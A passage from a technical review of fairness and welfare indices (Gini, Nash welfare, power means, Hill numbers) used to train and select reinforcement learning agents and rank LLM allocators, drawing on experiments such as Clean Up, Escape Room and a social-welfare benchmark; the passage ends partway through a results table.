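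The fault arises because the Gini coefficient leaves out the total. It depends only on shares, as Kleiber (2005) notes in *The Lorenz curve in economics and econometrics*. For costs, Hall and colleagues restore the total with the formula average cost × (1 + γG), where G is the Gini coefficient and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the options score 1.75 and 3, so the lower-cost option correctly ranks first. The upper limit on γ is important because at γ = 10 the scores would be 4 and 3, and the designer would again choose the option that costs both people more.

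Normalising scores can cause a different kind of reversal. Some designers divide each person's cost by the range of costs that person faces across the options, then add the results. In another example from Hall and colleagues, the options x = (2, 4), y = (4, 2) and z = (3, 3) list the costs to two people. Both people have a range of 2, so x and y tie with a total of 3. If z changes to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6, and x ranks above y because its total cost is 4/3 rather than 5/3, although neither x nor y has changed. A leaderboard that normalises by the best and worst results in its pool has the same weakness, because adding one unusual agent could change the order of two others.

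### What weighted sums cannot choose

Fairness is often included in training by giving each person or objective a weight and maximising the weighted sum. Some balanced outcomes never have the highest sum, whatever the weights. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a robot taxi that starts in one neighbourhood and has time for three steps before it must recharge. It can serve three rides where it is, for returns of (3, 0); serve one ride, drive to the second neighbourhood and serve one there, for (1, 1); or drive over immediately and serve two rides, for (0, 2).

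If the first neighbourhood has weight v and the second 1 − v, the three policies score 3v, 1 and 2(1 − v). The balanced policy beats the first only if v is below 1/3 and beats the third only if v is above 1/2, so no value of v ranks it first. It comes closest to ranking first at v = 0.4, where it scores 1 and the other two score 1.2. Nash welfare and the minimum both rank it first, since the other policies leave one neighbourhood with nothing. Every power mean with an exponent below about 0.63 ranks it first.

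On a graph, (1, 1) lies below the straight line between (3, 0) and (0, 2), and a weighted sum is always highest at one end of that line. No choice of weights will therefore select (1, 1), and a developer who tried a hundred of them might wrongly conclude that no balanced policy was possible.

With a nonlinear index, the best next action can depend on what people have already received. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the product of two people's total returns and can add either (1, 1) or (10, 0). Judged on future returns alone, (1, 1) is better because its product is 1 instead of 0. But if the two people already have (0, 10), adding (1, 1) gives (1, 11) and a product of 11, while adding (10, 0) gives (10, 10) and a product of 100. Standard reinforcement learning methods choose actions from the current state alone, so Peng and colleagues use a method that also tracks past rewards. Replacing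 a sum with a product in the reward may therefore require a different training algorithm.

### The order of averaging

Rankings can also reverse under the same index, depending on whether researchers apply it to each episode and then average the results (expected scalarised returns) or average over episodes first and then apply the index (scalarised expected returns).

Suppose a policy gives one person 10 and the other 0 in each episode, and they take turns receiving the 10. The policy scores 0 if we average the minimum from each episode, and 5 if we take the minimum of each person's average. A policy that gives each person 4 in every episode scores 4 by either method, so it ranks above the alternating policy by the first method and below it by the second.

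For any power mean with an exponent below 1, the first method never gives a higher score than the second. Peng and colleagues point out that a policy can be optimal under the second method and score 0 under the first.

In their taxi example, choosing (3, 0) in 40% of episodes and (0, 2) in the other 60% gives each neighbourhood an average of 1.2 rides, compared with 1 under the balanced policy. So the balanced policy is best only if every episode matters separately. Under the second method, the mixture has the higher minimum and the higher Nash welfare. The weighted sum with v = 0.4 still cannot identify this mixture, because it gives a score of 1.2 to always choosing (3, 0), always choosing (0, 2) and any mixture of the two.

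Which method is fairer depends on whether a good episode can make up for a bad one. People who receive money in alternate months can save some of it, so their average is a reasonable guide to how well off they are. But for a patient who needs medicine every day, a double supply does not make up for a week without any. Mandal and Gan average first, so their case for Nash welfare concerns people's long-run returns, and following it does not protect anyone from a disastrous episode.

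### How far the ecological analogy goes

In ecology, as in welfare, a single parameter controls how much small entries count. The match is closest when the entries are the species' shares of the community. For q between 0 and 1, the Hill number of order q ranks communities the same way as the power mean of their shares with exponent p = q, provided absent species are entered as zeros. A low q gives more influence to small shares, much as a low p gives more influence to small outcomes. Ecologists check whether two communities are comparable using right-tailed sums, which are the running totals of the dominance test, counted from the rarest species upwards.

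Crossings can be common in ecological data. Leinster examined published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf and found that the diversity profiles crossed for at least 53 of the 120 possible pairs of sites, or 44%. This is a reason not to dismiss reversals as mathematical curiosities, but it does not give an expected rate for AI agents, whose outcome vectors may be very different from counts of marine animals.

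The analogy fails when totals matter. A Hill number depends only on shares, so it would stay the same if every population in a community fell by 90%, while any power mean of the population sizes would also fall by 90%. In this respect a Hill number is more like the Gini coefficient than a welfare index, and an agent that maximised it could fail in the same way as one that chose (3, 3) over (1, 2).

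A Hill number can also rise because a population shrinks. In Leinster's estimates for the eight species of great ape, humans make up 99.99% of individuals, so the Hill number at q = 2 is barely above 1. If the human population fell from about 7.5 billion to 407,500, the estimated number of chimpanzees, the Hill number would rise to about 3.5. This correctly describes how evenly apes are divided among species, but it would be an absurd measure of how well apes are doing.

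A rare species also differs from a badly-off person, because its few members may all be thriving while the animals in a common species may be starving. Giving more weight to the worst-off expresses a view about whose interests deserve priority, whereas giving more weight to rare species may reflect an interest in variety, ecosystem function or preventing extinction.

An agent that commits 98 thefts and 2 killings has a Hill number of about 1.04 at q = 2, and so does one that commits 2 thefts and 98 killings, because the formula does not account for which harm is worse. Leinster describes an extension that gives each species a value, and a harm benchmark could likewise give each kind of harm a severity. The designer would have to choose those severities on moral grounds, since how often each harm occurs does not determine how bad it is.

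## Experiments that train agents on different welfare indices

In a simulated conservation task, an agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and northern abalone, which is difficult because otters eat abalone. At each step, the agent receives both population sizes and chooses one of five actions: introduce otters, act against poaching, control the number of otters, divide its effort between the last two, or do nothing. According to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), poaching and oil spills also affect the populations. The reward has two parts, the population density of each species, so a developer has to decide how to combine them.

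In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on the average of the two rewards, which is equivalent to training on the sum. They trained two others to raise the minimum, one with an older method and one with their own. The table gives each agent's returns for the two species and its score on four indices.

| Training objective | Returns | Sum | Nash welfare (geometric mean) | Minimum | Gini coefficient |
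|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 and 87 | 91 | about 18.7 | 4 | about 0.46 |
| Minimum, older method | 22 and 29 | 51 | about 25.3 | 22 | about 0.07 |
| Minimum, new method | 27 and 38 | 65 | about 32.0 | 27 | about 0.08 |

The sum-trained agent let one species dominate, presumably the abalone, since the paper lists the otters first. Training on the minimum with the new method reduced the total by 29% but made the smaller return almost seven times as large. Under power means, the sum-trained agent scores higher than the new method only when the exponent is above about 0.51, so even moderate concern for the worse-off species reverses the ranking. The new method is also better than the older one for both species, but the older one has the better Gini coefficient.

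The minimum is hard to train on directly because it depends on totals over a whole run. Park and colleagues therefore train on a weighted sum and keep adjusting the weights. For any fixed weights that add up to 1, the best achievable weighted sum is at least as high as the best achievable minimum. The algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise the best achievable weighted sum, which at its lowest equals the best achievable minimum. In practice, this shifts weight towards whichever part of the reward the agent is neglecting.

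Even with the right weights, a weighted sum can give the same score to policies that leave one party with nothing and to a mixture that serves both, as in the taxi example from Peng and colleagues. The new method adds a small bonus for randomness, which breaks the tie in favour of a mixture.

This bonus also complicates the otter comparison, because the sum-trained agent differed in its learning algorithm as well as its index. A second experiment separates the effect of the index from that of the algorithm. In a simulated road junction, four times as many cars arrive from the north and south as from the east and west, and the rewards are negative waiting times. The worst-served direction scored −1,455 under the new method and −2,397 under training on the average. When Park and colleagues turned off the weight adjustment and left the rest of their algorithm unchanged, the gap between the busy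 and quiet roads widened again, much as it had under training on the average. This is good evidence that the objective caused the difference, at least at this junction.

### Steering a sum-trained agent

A developer may find out what people care about only after training an agent, and retraining can be expensive. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could steer an agent trained on a sum objective while it ran, without retraining it. They steered it towards a generalised Gini welfare function, which Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) had used as a training objective in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*.

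This function sorts the outcomes from worst to best, multiplies each by a weight that shrinks as the outcomes improve, and adds the results. Equal weights give utilitarian welfare, and putting all the weight on the worst outcome gives minimum welfare. Unlike the Gini coefficient, the function rises whenever anyone gains. With two species and weights that add up to 1, returns of 27 and 38 score higher than returns of 4 and 87 once the weight on the smaller return exceeds about 0.68.

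To steer the agent, Siddique and colleagues first let it run with some random actions and record both parts of the reward. They then train a second network, the critic, to predict how much each action will add to welfare by the end of the episode. Because the welfare function is nonlinear, the critic also needs as input what each species has accumulated so far. At run time, the method multiplies the probability of each action by e^(λ × critic's score) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The number λ sets the strength of the steering, and λ = 0 leaves the agent unchanged.

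For example, suppose the original agent chooses the first of two actions 70% of the time, and the critic scores the actions −1 and +1. At λ = 0.5, the probabilities become 46% and 54%. An action that the original agent never takes keeps a probability of zero, however highly the critic scores it.

Siddique and colleagues tried this on the otter task with three standard learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, over 20 random seeds. The sum-trained agents again favoured the dominant species. Agents trained directly on the generalised Gini function protected the weaker species better but reached a lower total. The steered agents had the highest minimum population and a competitive total, and they often matched or beat the directly trained agents on the generalised Gini function.

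The results were less consistent in a second task, where an agent harvests four crops that regrow at different rates. Each cell gives the total return followed by the return from the least-harvested crop, averaged over evaluation runs.

| Algorithm | Trained on the sum | Trained on the sum, then steered | Trained on generalised Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700; 0.01 | 804; 0.03 | 483; 52 |
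| A2C | 600; 0.01 | 695; 0.02 | 614; 0.00 |
| DQN | 530; 0.09 | 639; 0.22 | 619; 0.05 |

With PPO, the agent trained on the sum got almost its entire return from one crop, while the agent trained on generalised Gini welfare harvested all four, with a total return 31% lower. With A2C, the agent trained on generalised Gini welfare in the same environment still relied on one crop. Readers of an experiment that used only one of these algorithms might have wrongly assumed that its result applied to the other.

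Steering raised the total in all three rows but did almost nothing for the least-harvested crop. One likely reason is that steering can only reweight actions the original agent already considers, and these agents had learned to stay with a single crop. The otter task has only five actions and two species, so a modest change in action probabilities may be enough there.

The reduction in total return from training for fairness also varied between environments. In a maze with three types of resource, training PPO on generalised Gini welfare raised the smallest return from 0.03 to 57 and reduced the total by only 3%, from 290 to 280.

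These experiments can isolate the effect of an index because researchers can rerun a small simulator many times and read off exactly how each species or crop is doing. The steering method depends on that information. A developer whose agent affected real people would have to measure how each person was faring, and measurement errors would affect the steering. The crop experiment was also limited to five seeds, and the totals for sum-trained A2C had a standard deviation of 156, larger than the 95-point gain from steering.

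### A few policies for every exponent

Kim and colleagues look for a small set of policies, called a portfolio, that contains a good choice for every power mean from the minimum to the ordinary mean, so a developer does not have to settle on one exponent. The developer sets a tolerance α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, at every exponent p up to 1, some policy in the portfolio must achieve at least 90% of the best possible score.

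The algorithm works upwards from the minimum:

1. It starts at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of people or groups. For 12 groups and α = 0.9, this is about −23.6. At lower exponents, the power mean is so close to the minimum that the best policy at p₀ is good enough for all of them.
2. It finds the best policy at the current exponent and adds it to the portfolio.
3. It searches for a higher exponent up to which this policy stays within the tolerance. Scores rise with p, so if the policy's score at exponent a is at least α times the best score at a higher exponent b, the policy is good enough everywhere between a and b. The algorithm repeatedly halves the range until it finds such a b.
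4. It moves to b and returns to step 2, stopping once it reaches p = 1.

Suppose the only available policies are the earlier agents A, with outcomes of 10, 10 and 1, and B, with 6 for everyone. The algorithm starts with B, which has the higher minimum. If α is 0.85, it stops there, because B's score of 6 is about 86% of A's score of 7 at p = 1. If α is 0.9, it also adds A, because B's score is less than 90% of A's when p is above about 0.82. With α at 0.85, B alone is therefore close enough to the best score at every exponent, even though two of the three people get only 6 under B and would get 10 under A.

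The proof also gives an upper limit on how many policies a portfolio needs. The limit depends on α and on the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards, but not on the number of people. If the highest reward is ten times the lowest and α is 0.9, the limit is roughly 45 policies. In the experiments, portfolios of ten or fewer policies came very close to the best score at every exponent tested.

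Kim and colleagues tested portfolios in three domains. The table shows the worst result across the exponents they checked, as a share of the best score they found at that exponent.

| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster aid | Health programme | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 92.4% | 66% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 98.2% | 61% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 98.2% | 97% |
| Largest tested (5, 7 and 10) | 100% | 100% | 99% |

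In the disaster domain, an agency divides limited aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods, which differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. If a group receives less than it needs, there is a 30% chance that its need will grow. Kim and colleagues built 10,000 policies from six priorities, such as serving the poorest or the most populous groups first, and mixtures of them. The best policy changed with the exponent p, and the policies in the portfolio met the needs of different groups. Choosing five exponents at random and taking the best policy for each guaranteed only 88.9%, so the guarantee depends on which exponents are chosen as well as how many.

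The health domain uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends new and expectant mothers automated voice messages about health. Health workers can phone a limited number of participants each week to encourage them to keep listening. The experiment simulated 12 weeks for 2,100 participants and chose among 200 policies, each trained on a different reward function. A language model helped design these functions to reflect priorities such as reaching older or poorer participants.

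One portfolio for the health programme contained three policies, and each distributed the benefits differently across age and education brackets, compared with a baseline that rewarded engagement equally for everyone. Yet a single well-chosen policy could achieve at least 92.4% of the best score at every exponent. The exponent may therefore have little effect on the programme's score while the choice of policy has a large effect on a particular age group. Because the power means treat all parties alike, a developer cannot use them to decide which group ought to come first.

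In the taxi domain, a driver on a six-by-six grid serves four routes, some harder than others, and can carry only one passenger at a time. This domain gives the most direct evidence about training, because Kim and colleagues trained its policies to maximise particular power means. In the other two domains, they built the policies in advance and used the index only to choose among them. A single policy could fall to 66% of the best score at some exponent, so an agent trained for one power mean can do badly on another.

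Finding the best policy for many exponents takes a lot of computation, and the five-policy disaster portfolio required 62 such searches. A version of the algorithm that uses fewer searches starts near the minimum, tries p = 1, and then repeatedly tries the midpoint of the range that appears to have the worst coverage. It reached 92.1% with five searches in the disaster domain and 99% with seven in the health domain.

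### When training on an index is not the best way to raise it

In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) found several cases in which an agent trained on an index scored no higher on it than an agent trained on something else. Their simulated agents gather berries to survive. Each can collect only one colour, some colours are more plentiful than others, and agents can throw berries to one another.

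Egoistic agents learn only from their own reward. The others also receive a bonus after an action that improves the outcome according to an ethical principle, and a penalty after one that worsens it. The utilitarian principle judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's utility, the maximin principle by the lowest utility, and the egalitarian principle by the total distance of utilities from the average. A fifth type, PriENE, averages the bonuses and penalties from all three principles. Woodgate and Ajmeri ran each type for 1,000 episodes, each ending after 200 steps or when every agent had died.

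| Type of agent | Gini coefficient | Fewest berries | Total berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

The PriENE agents had a lower Gini coefficient than the egalitarian agents, a higher minimum than the maximin agents and a higher total than the utilitarian agents. But the egalitarian agents had the highest minimum, and the maximin agents had the highest total. The maximin agents were trained on the minimum, yet theirs was 2.09, barely above the egoists' 2.06.

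Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary and give no margins of error, so the difference between Gini coefficients of 0.37 and 0.38 may be due to chance. The difference between minimums of 2.09 and 3.23 is harder to dismiss as chance, but it also needs replication.

The utilitarian result may have to do with survival. Dividing total berries by steps survived gives about 0.77 berries per step for the utilitarian agents and 0.75 for the maximin agents. The utilitarian agents seem to have gathered faster, but their societies died out sooner. Helping the worst-off could increase the total over a whole episode by keeping more agents alive, even if it slows gathering at first.

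The training signals also differ from the final measures. Agents get a bonus when the sum rises, regardless of how much it rises, so they have little reason to prefer a large improvement to a small one. The egalitarian signal uses distances from the average at each step, whereas the Gini coefficient in the table uses berries accumulated over the episode. The PriENE agents therefore beat agents trained on rough substitutes for the final measures, so the result is weaker evidence against training on the measures themselves. Siddique and colleagues' experiments have a similar mismatch, because they train the critic to raise welfare within each episode but score agents on the welfare of average returns.

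An index can also be a poor training signal because it rarely changes. Park and colleagues placed four objects in a maze, one of the first type and three of the second. An agent could collect them all, so (1, 3) is the best outcome on the sum, the minimum and Nash welfare. Any difference between the trained agents must come from how they learned. The agent trained on the average collected 0.76 objects of the first type and 2.56 of the second. The agent trained with the older minimum-based method collected 0.64 and 0.60, so it was worse even on the minimum. That method gives the agent nothing to learn from until it has found both types, which seldom happens early in training. The agent trained with the newer method, which adjusts weights on a sum, collected 0.96 and 2.88.

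Training an agent to maximise the sum does not always produce the highest sum. In the crop experiment, steering PPO towards generalised Gini welfare raised the sum from 700 to 804. The original agent had evidently not found the policy with the highest sum, and the steering may have helped by moving it towards crops it had neglected. In the taxi domain, an eight-policy portfolio that should have guaranteed 90% of the best score reached only 87%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exact optima.

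*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) proves that even coming close to the highest expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, including in environments small enough for an agent to store a separate value for every state and action. However, the paper's algorithm, which trains on Nash welfare and takes past rewards into account, achieved higher Nash welfare than methods that train on weighted sums.

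A developer can therefore reasonably start by training agents on the index they care about, but should also train agents on other objectives and score them all on that index. In the berry simulation, the egalitarian agents achieved the highest minimum, and the agents trained on the minimum achieved the highest total.

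## Experiments that select among trained agents by different indices

Mohamed and colleagues, who in October 2026 chose winners from one pool of agents by total return and again by Nash welfare, mainly wanted to find out whether agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. They trained groups with three kinds of social preference, an extra term in each agent's objective that depends on how the others are doing:

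- Benevolent agents gain when the others' average outcome rises.
- Ratio agents weigh their own outcome and the others' in a fixed proportion.
- Inequity-averse agents lose reward when they are ahead of the others or behind them.

In some groups, agents could read one another's true rewards. In others, each agent estimated what it would have earned in another agent's position. The groups cooperated in very different ways, so they are a good test of whether the selection rule matters.

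### The three games

In Escape Room, each agent chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at the door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. If at least half the agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent standing there gets 10 points. With five agents, three must pull, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17.

Mohamed and colleagues took the game Clean Up from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). It takes place on a grid with a river and an orchard. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats, but apples stop growing when waste fills the river, and agents earn nothing for cleaning it.

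In Commons Harvest, agents also get 1 point per apple. An apple is more likely to grow back if others remain nearby, and it cannot grow back if none do, so a patch never recovers once agents strip it. Each agent can also fire a beam, which makes it lose 1 point and takes 50 points from any agent the beam hits.

### The selection rule

For every candidate setting, Mohamed and colleagues trained three groups that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance events. They scored the candidate by the mean of the index across those groups minus its standard deviation, which favours candidates whose results vary little between seeds. For example, a candidate with totals of 1,600, 1,500 and 800 has a mean of 1,300 but scores only 864, so it ranks below one with totals of 1,100, 1,050 and 1,000, which scores 1,000. They then retrained each winning setting on eight new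 seeds.

Their version of Nash welfare for n agents, with average returns r₁ to rₙ, is

NW = ((1 + y₁) × (1 + y₂) × … × (1 + yₙ))^(1/n) − 1, where yᵢ is rᵢ + c, or 0 if that is negative

The shift constant c is 5 in Escape Room, where returns can be negative, and 0 in the other two games. Adding 1 to each entry keeps the score above zero when one agent earns nothing, so the formula can still rank such groups. For example, if four agents had 382.5 apples each and a fifth had none, the ordinary geometric mean would be 0, but this formula gives about 116.

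### Eaters and cleaners

The table shows how some of the five-agent groups did in Clean Up on the eight new seeds.

| Group | Total apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
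| No social preference | 248 | 37 | 5 |

The benevolent group with true rewards gathered the most, but it had divided into eaters and cleaners. Its richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The inequity-averse group with estimated rewards gathered about 12% less, and each of its agents ate about a fifth of the apples. Its two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, fairly close to an equal share of 40%. Specialising counts as good behaviour in this game when judged by total return, even if the cleaners never eat, whereas taking part in both jobs counts as good when judged by Nash welfare.

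The two groups differ much more clearly in Nash welfare than in production. The 95% interval for the first group's total production is 1,530 ± 289, which includes the second group's 1,353. The intervals for Nash welfare, 70 ± 34 and 270 ± 19, are far apart.

The selection rule picked a slightly different pair of groups. Across the whole pool, the candidate with the highest total return on the tuning seeds was a ratio group with true rewards, which later gathered 1,405 apples with a Nash welfare of 65. The candidate with the highest Nash score was the inequity-averse group in the table. Selecting on Nash welfare instead of total return therefore reduced the harvest by about 4% and raised the poorest agent's share from 5 apples to 252.

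The choice of index usually made little difference. Groups that gathered more apples generally had higher Nash welfare too, because in the least productive groups hardly anyone ate. The two measures diverged only among candidates that gathered more than about 1,000 apples. When Mohamed and colleagues compared settings of the same learning method, switching between the two indices changed which setting was selected for only 5 of 21 methods.

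Nash welfare does not always favour sharing the work, as the results with seven agents make clear.

| Group of seven | Total apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | 2,609 | 80 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 1,953 | 199 | 34 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 1,069 | 151 | 116 |

Each index ranks a different group first. The second group also had the highest Nash welfare on the tuning seeds, although its two poorest agents did 86% of the cleaning and received 5% of the apples. In the third group, the two poorest did 34% of the cleaning and received 24% of the apples, but its harvest was so much smaller that the group's Nash welfare was lower. A developer who wants the work shared would have to select on the minimum or measure the division of labour directly.

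In groups of three, the agents in the most productive group had average returns of 585, 425 and 0, while those in an inequity-averse group had average returns of 361, 243 and 216. The most productive group ranks higher by power mean only when the exponent is above about 0.66.

Kim and Sycara (2025) note in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* that the same division of roles often appears in Clean Up, and that training on the collective return makes it worse by encouraging some agents to clean all the time. Human players face the same trade-off. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), participants who contributed more than the rest of their group collected fewer apples, although groups that contributed more collected more on average.

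In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five language models play a harder version in which the cleaning tools follow hidden rules. They measured the division of labour by the "effective number of cleaners", 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. This is the Hill number of order 2, with agents in place of species. If the two poorest agents in each group split their part of the cleaning evenly, and the other three did the same with theirs, Mohamed and colleagues' most productive five-agent group had about 2.2 effective cleaners and the inequity-averse group about 4.8.

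The number fell over five rounds of play for nearly every model. A low number can mean efficient specialisation or free-riding, so Guo and colleagues also measured the team's total cleaning. Several models cleaned less in later rounds and earned less. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average return and one of the most even distributions, so a developer choosing among these models would have had little need to trade average return for evenness. Each model played only three random configurations of the game.

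### Who pays for the lever

In Escape Room, several of Mohamed and colleagues' five-agent groups reached the best possible total of 17. In each of these groups, three agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost a point each time, while the other two walked out with 10 each. Selecting on Nash welfare could not produce a fairer group because the pool did not contain one.

They therefore changed the training for some groups by giving each agent a ledger, a running record of how all the agents had fared in past episodes. An agent that had been ahead gained less from further rewards. The table compares the outcome for an inequity-averse group that used the ledger with two other outcomes.

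| Group of five | Total | Nash welfare (c = 5) | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pulls the lever | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| The same three always pull | 17 | 6.96 | −1 |
| The lever role is shared | 13.08 | 7.50 | 1.27 |

Total return ranks the fixed roles first. Nash welfare and the minimum both rank sharing higher. In all eight groups with the ledger, every agent finished with a positive average return. The minimum ranks a group that never escapes above one with fixed roles, because no agent loses points when the group does nothing.

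With sharing, the total is almost a quarter below the best because the agents have no way to agree on whose turn it is. Each agent pulls the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If they choose independently, the probability that exactly three of the five pull is 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or 18%, which matches the frequency Mohamed and colleagues observed. In the other episodes, either too few agents pull the lever to open the door at the first step, or more pull it than are needed.

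The Nash ranking depends on the shift constant c. With fixed roles, the formula multiplies two entries of 16 by three entries of 5, takes the fifth root and subtracts 1, which gives 6.96. A larger shift makes the entries proportionally more alike and brings the ranking closer to a ranking by total. With c = 14, the fixed roles would rank first even if the sharing group split its 13.08 points equally. The game gives no reason to prefer c = 5, so a developer who selects on this formula should check whether the winner stays the same under other reasonable shifts.

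With seven agents, the two indices selected different strengths for the ledger. Nash welfare selected a stronger setting that reached 72% of the best total. A weaker setting produced a higher total but left the poorest agent with a loss.

### Equal and unproductive

In Commons Harvest, selecting on Nash welfare could leave a group no more productive than one with no social preference at all.

| Group of seven | Total | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return |
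|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 416 | 35.9 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards, selected on total | 271 | 15.2 | 0.3 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards, selected on Nash welfare | 209 | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| No social preference | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 |
| Rescaled own reward | 302 | 42.0 | 31.2 |

The first group's total is misleading, because one agent took about 560 of the 657 points. Nash welfare reflects this inequality, but it also gives a fairly high score to agents that strip the orchard quickly and evenly. On average, the agents selected on Nash welfare (fourth row) ate their apples within the first 50 or so steps of a 1,000-step episode, as did agents with no social preference. They were equal because each had little, which Mohamed and colleagues call the failure mode of the metric.

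Whether the fourth row is worse than the third depends on what the developer values. The total is 62 points lower, but the poorest agent gets 27 points instead of almost none, and many people would accept that exchange. The stronger objection is that a high Nash score in this game is poor evidence of cooperation. A control in the last row had the highest Nash score of any group, even though its agents ignored one another and learned from a rescaled version of their own reward. The control also beat the fourth row on the total and the minimum, so equality did not require the fourth row's low harvest.

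Mohamed and colleagues report the total, Nash welfare and the lowest return together because each has a weakness on its own. The total does not show when a cleaner in Clean Up has eaten nothing. Nash welfare can look respectable when everyone does equally badly. The lowest return identifies neglected agents, but if it were the only measure, the best policy in Escape Room without the ledger would be to leave the lever untouched.

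### How much of the selection is luck

An agent selected for its score on an index may not keep its advantage when retrained. For the ratio agents with true rewards in Clean Up, the setting selected on total return gathered 1,405 apples on the new seeds, with a Nash welfare of 65. The setting selected on Nash welfare gathered 1,710, with a Nash welfare of 61, and left one agent with nothing. Each setting did better on the index that was not used to select it. Three tuning seeds were probably too few to separate the two settings on either measure. The intervals for the totals, ± 316 and ± 499, overlap widely, so the result is not evidence that selecting on Nash welfare is a good way to find productive agents.

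Nash welfare is especially unstable when one agent has almost nothing. If the poorest of five agents goes from 0 apples to 15, its entry in the formula rises from 1 to 16 and the score increases by about three quarters. A few apples collected by chance on one tuning seed could therefore change which setting is selected.

Totals can be unstable too. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues selected two settings for benevolent agents, which added estimates of other agents' rewards to their own. On the new seeds, the setting selected on total return ended with an average total of −1,604, and the setting selected on Nash welfare ended with 214. The first average and its very wide interval would be consistent with seven groups that gathered about 390 points each and one that lost more than 15,000 in beam fights. Results on the tuning seeds evidently did not reveal this risk.

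Reinforcement learning researchers have found similar problems when selecting by a single measure. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for reward functions with two methods, scored each candidate on three seeds per task and retested the finalists on ten. The top candidate from an adaptive search fell from 0.707 to 0.587, while the top candidate from a random search rose from 0.610 to 0.632, which reversed their order. Metoyer attributes the fall to the winner's curse, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably partly due to luck. The winner's curse does not explain why all three finalists from the random search improved.

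Luck has the most influence on comparisons among the best candidates, from which the winner is chosen. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of comparisons, but that the two kinds of variation were similar in size within the best quarter of settings.

When data are limited, selecting for the welfare of the worst-off can harm them. In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) tuned prediction programs either by total error or by error on the worst-served group, in a simulation designed to make the two conflict. With 26,000 training points, each criterion gave the better result on its own measure. With 260, one method had a higher error on the worst-served group when tuned by that group's error than when tuned by total error. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that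 tuning by total error is often more reliable when data are limited. That advice would be risky in Clean Up, where the groups with the highest totals repeatedly left an agent with almost nothing across seeds. Running more tuning seeds would be a better remedy there.

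## One leaderboard of AI allocators scored by several indices

Re-scoring a published leaderboard with a different index leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged, so any change in ranking comes from the index rather than from training or luck. The Social Welfare Function benchmark suits this because Shi and colleagues list each model's average fairness (1 − Gini) and average efficiency (return on investment) alongside its score.

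In the benchmark, a language model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns research questions and mathematics problems to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models. The mayor starts with a profile of each recipient's results on standard tests. If a recipient fails a task, the mayor can give it to another. After each attempt, the mayor receives each recipient's record, the return on investment so far and the Gini coefficient.

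Shi and colleagues built 63 cases, each with 50 tasks on which the same recipients tend to succeed, so a mayor seeking a high return has a lasting reason to favour a few recipients. They measured the resources an attempt uses as the length of the recipient's answer divided by the speed at which its model produces text.

The figures below come from the October 2025 version of the paper. The version Shi and colleagues published in July 2026, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, also covers 20 models and concludes that most favour efficiency. The 20 models in the table date from March to September 2025, so the table is useful for studying the index but not for choosing among current models.

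### Four different leaders

The table shows eight of the 20 models, with their ranks in brackets. The last column is average fairness multiplied by average efficiency. That column and the separate ranks for fairness and efficiency are new calculations from the published figures, as are the other re-scorings in this section.

| Model | Fairness | Efficiency | Published score | Product of the two averages |
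|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 (3) | 53.89 (11) | 30.13 (1) | 32.0 (2) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.531 (6) | 59.38 (6) | 29.04 (2) | 31.5 (3) |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 (1) | 47.61 (15) | 28.48 (3) | 30.3 (5) |
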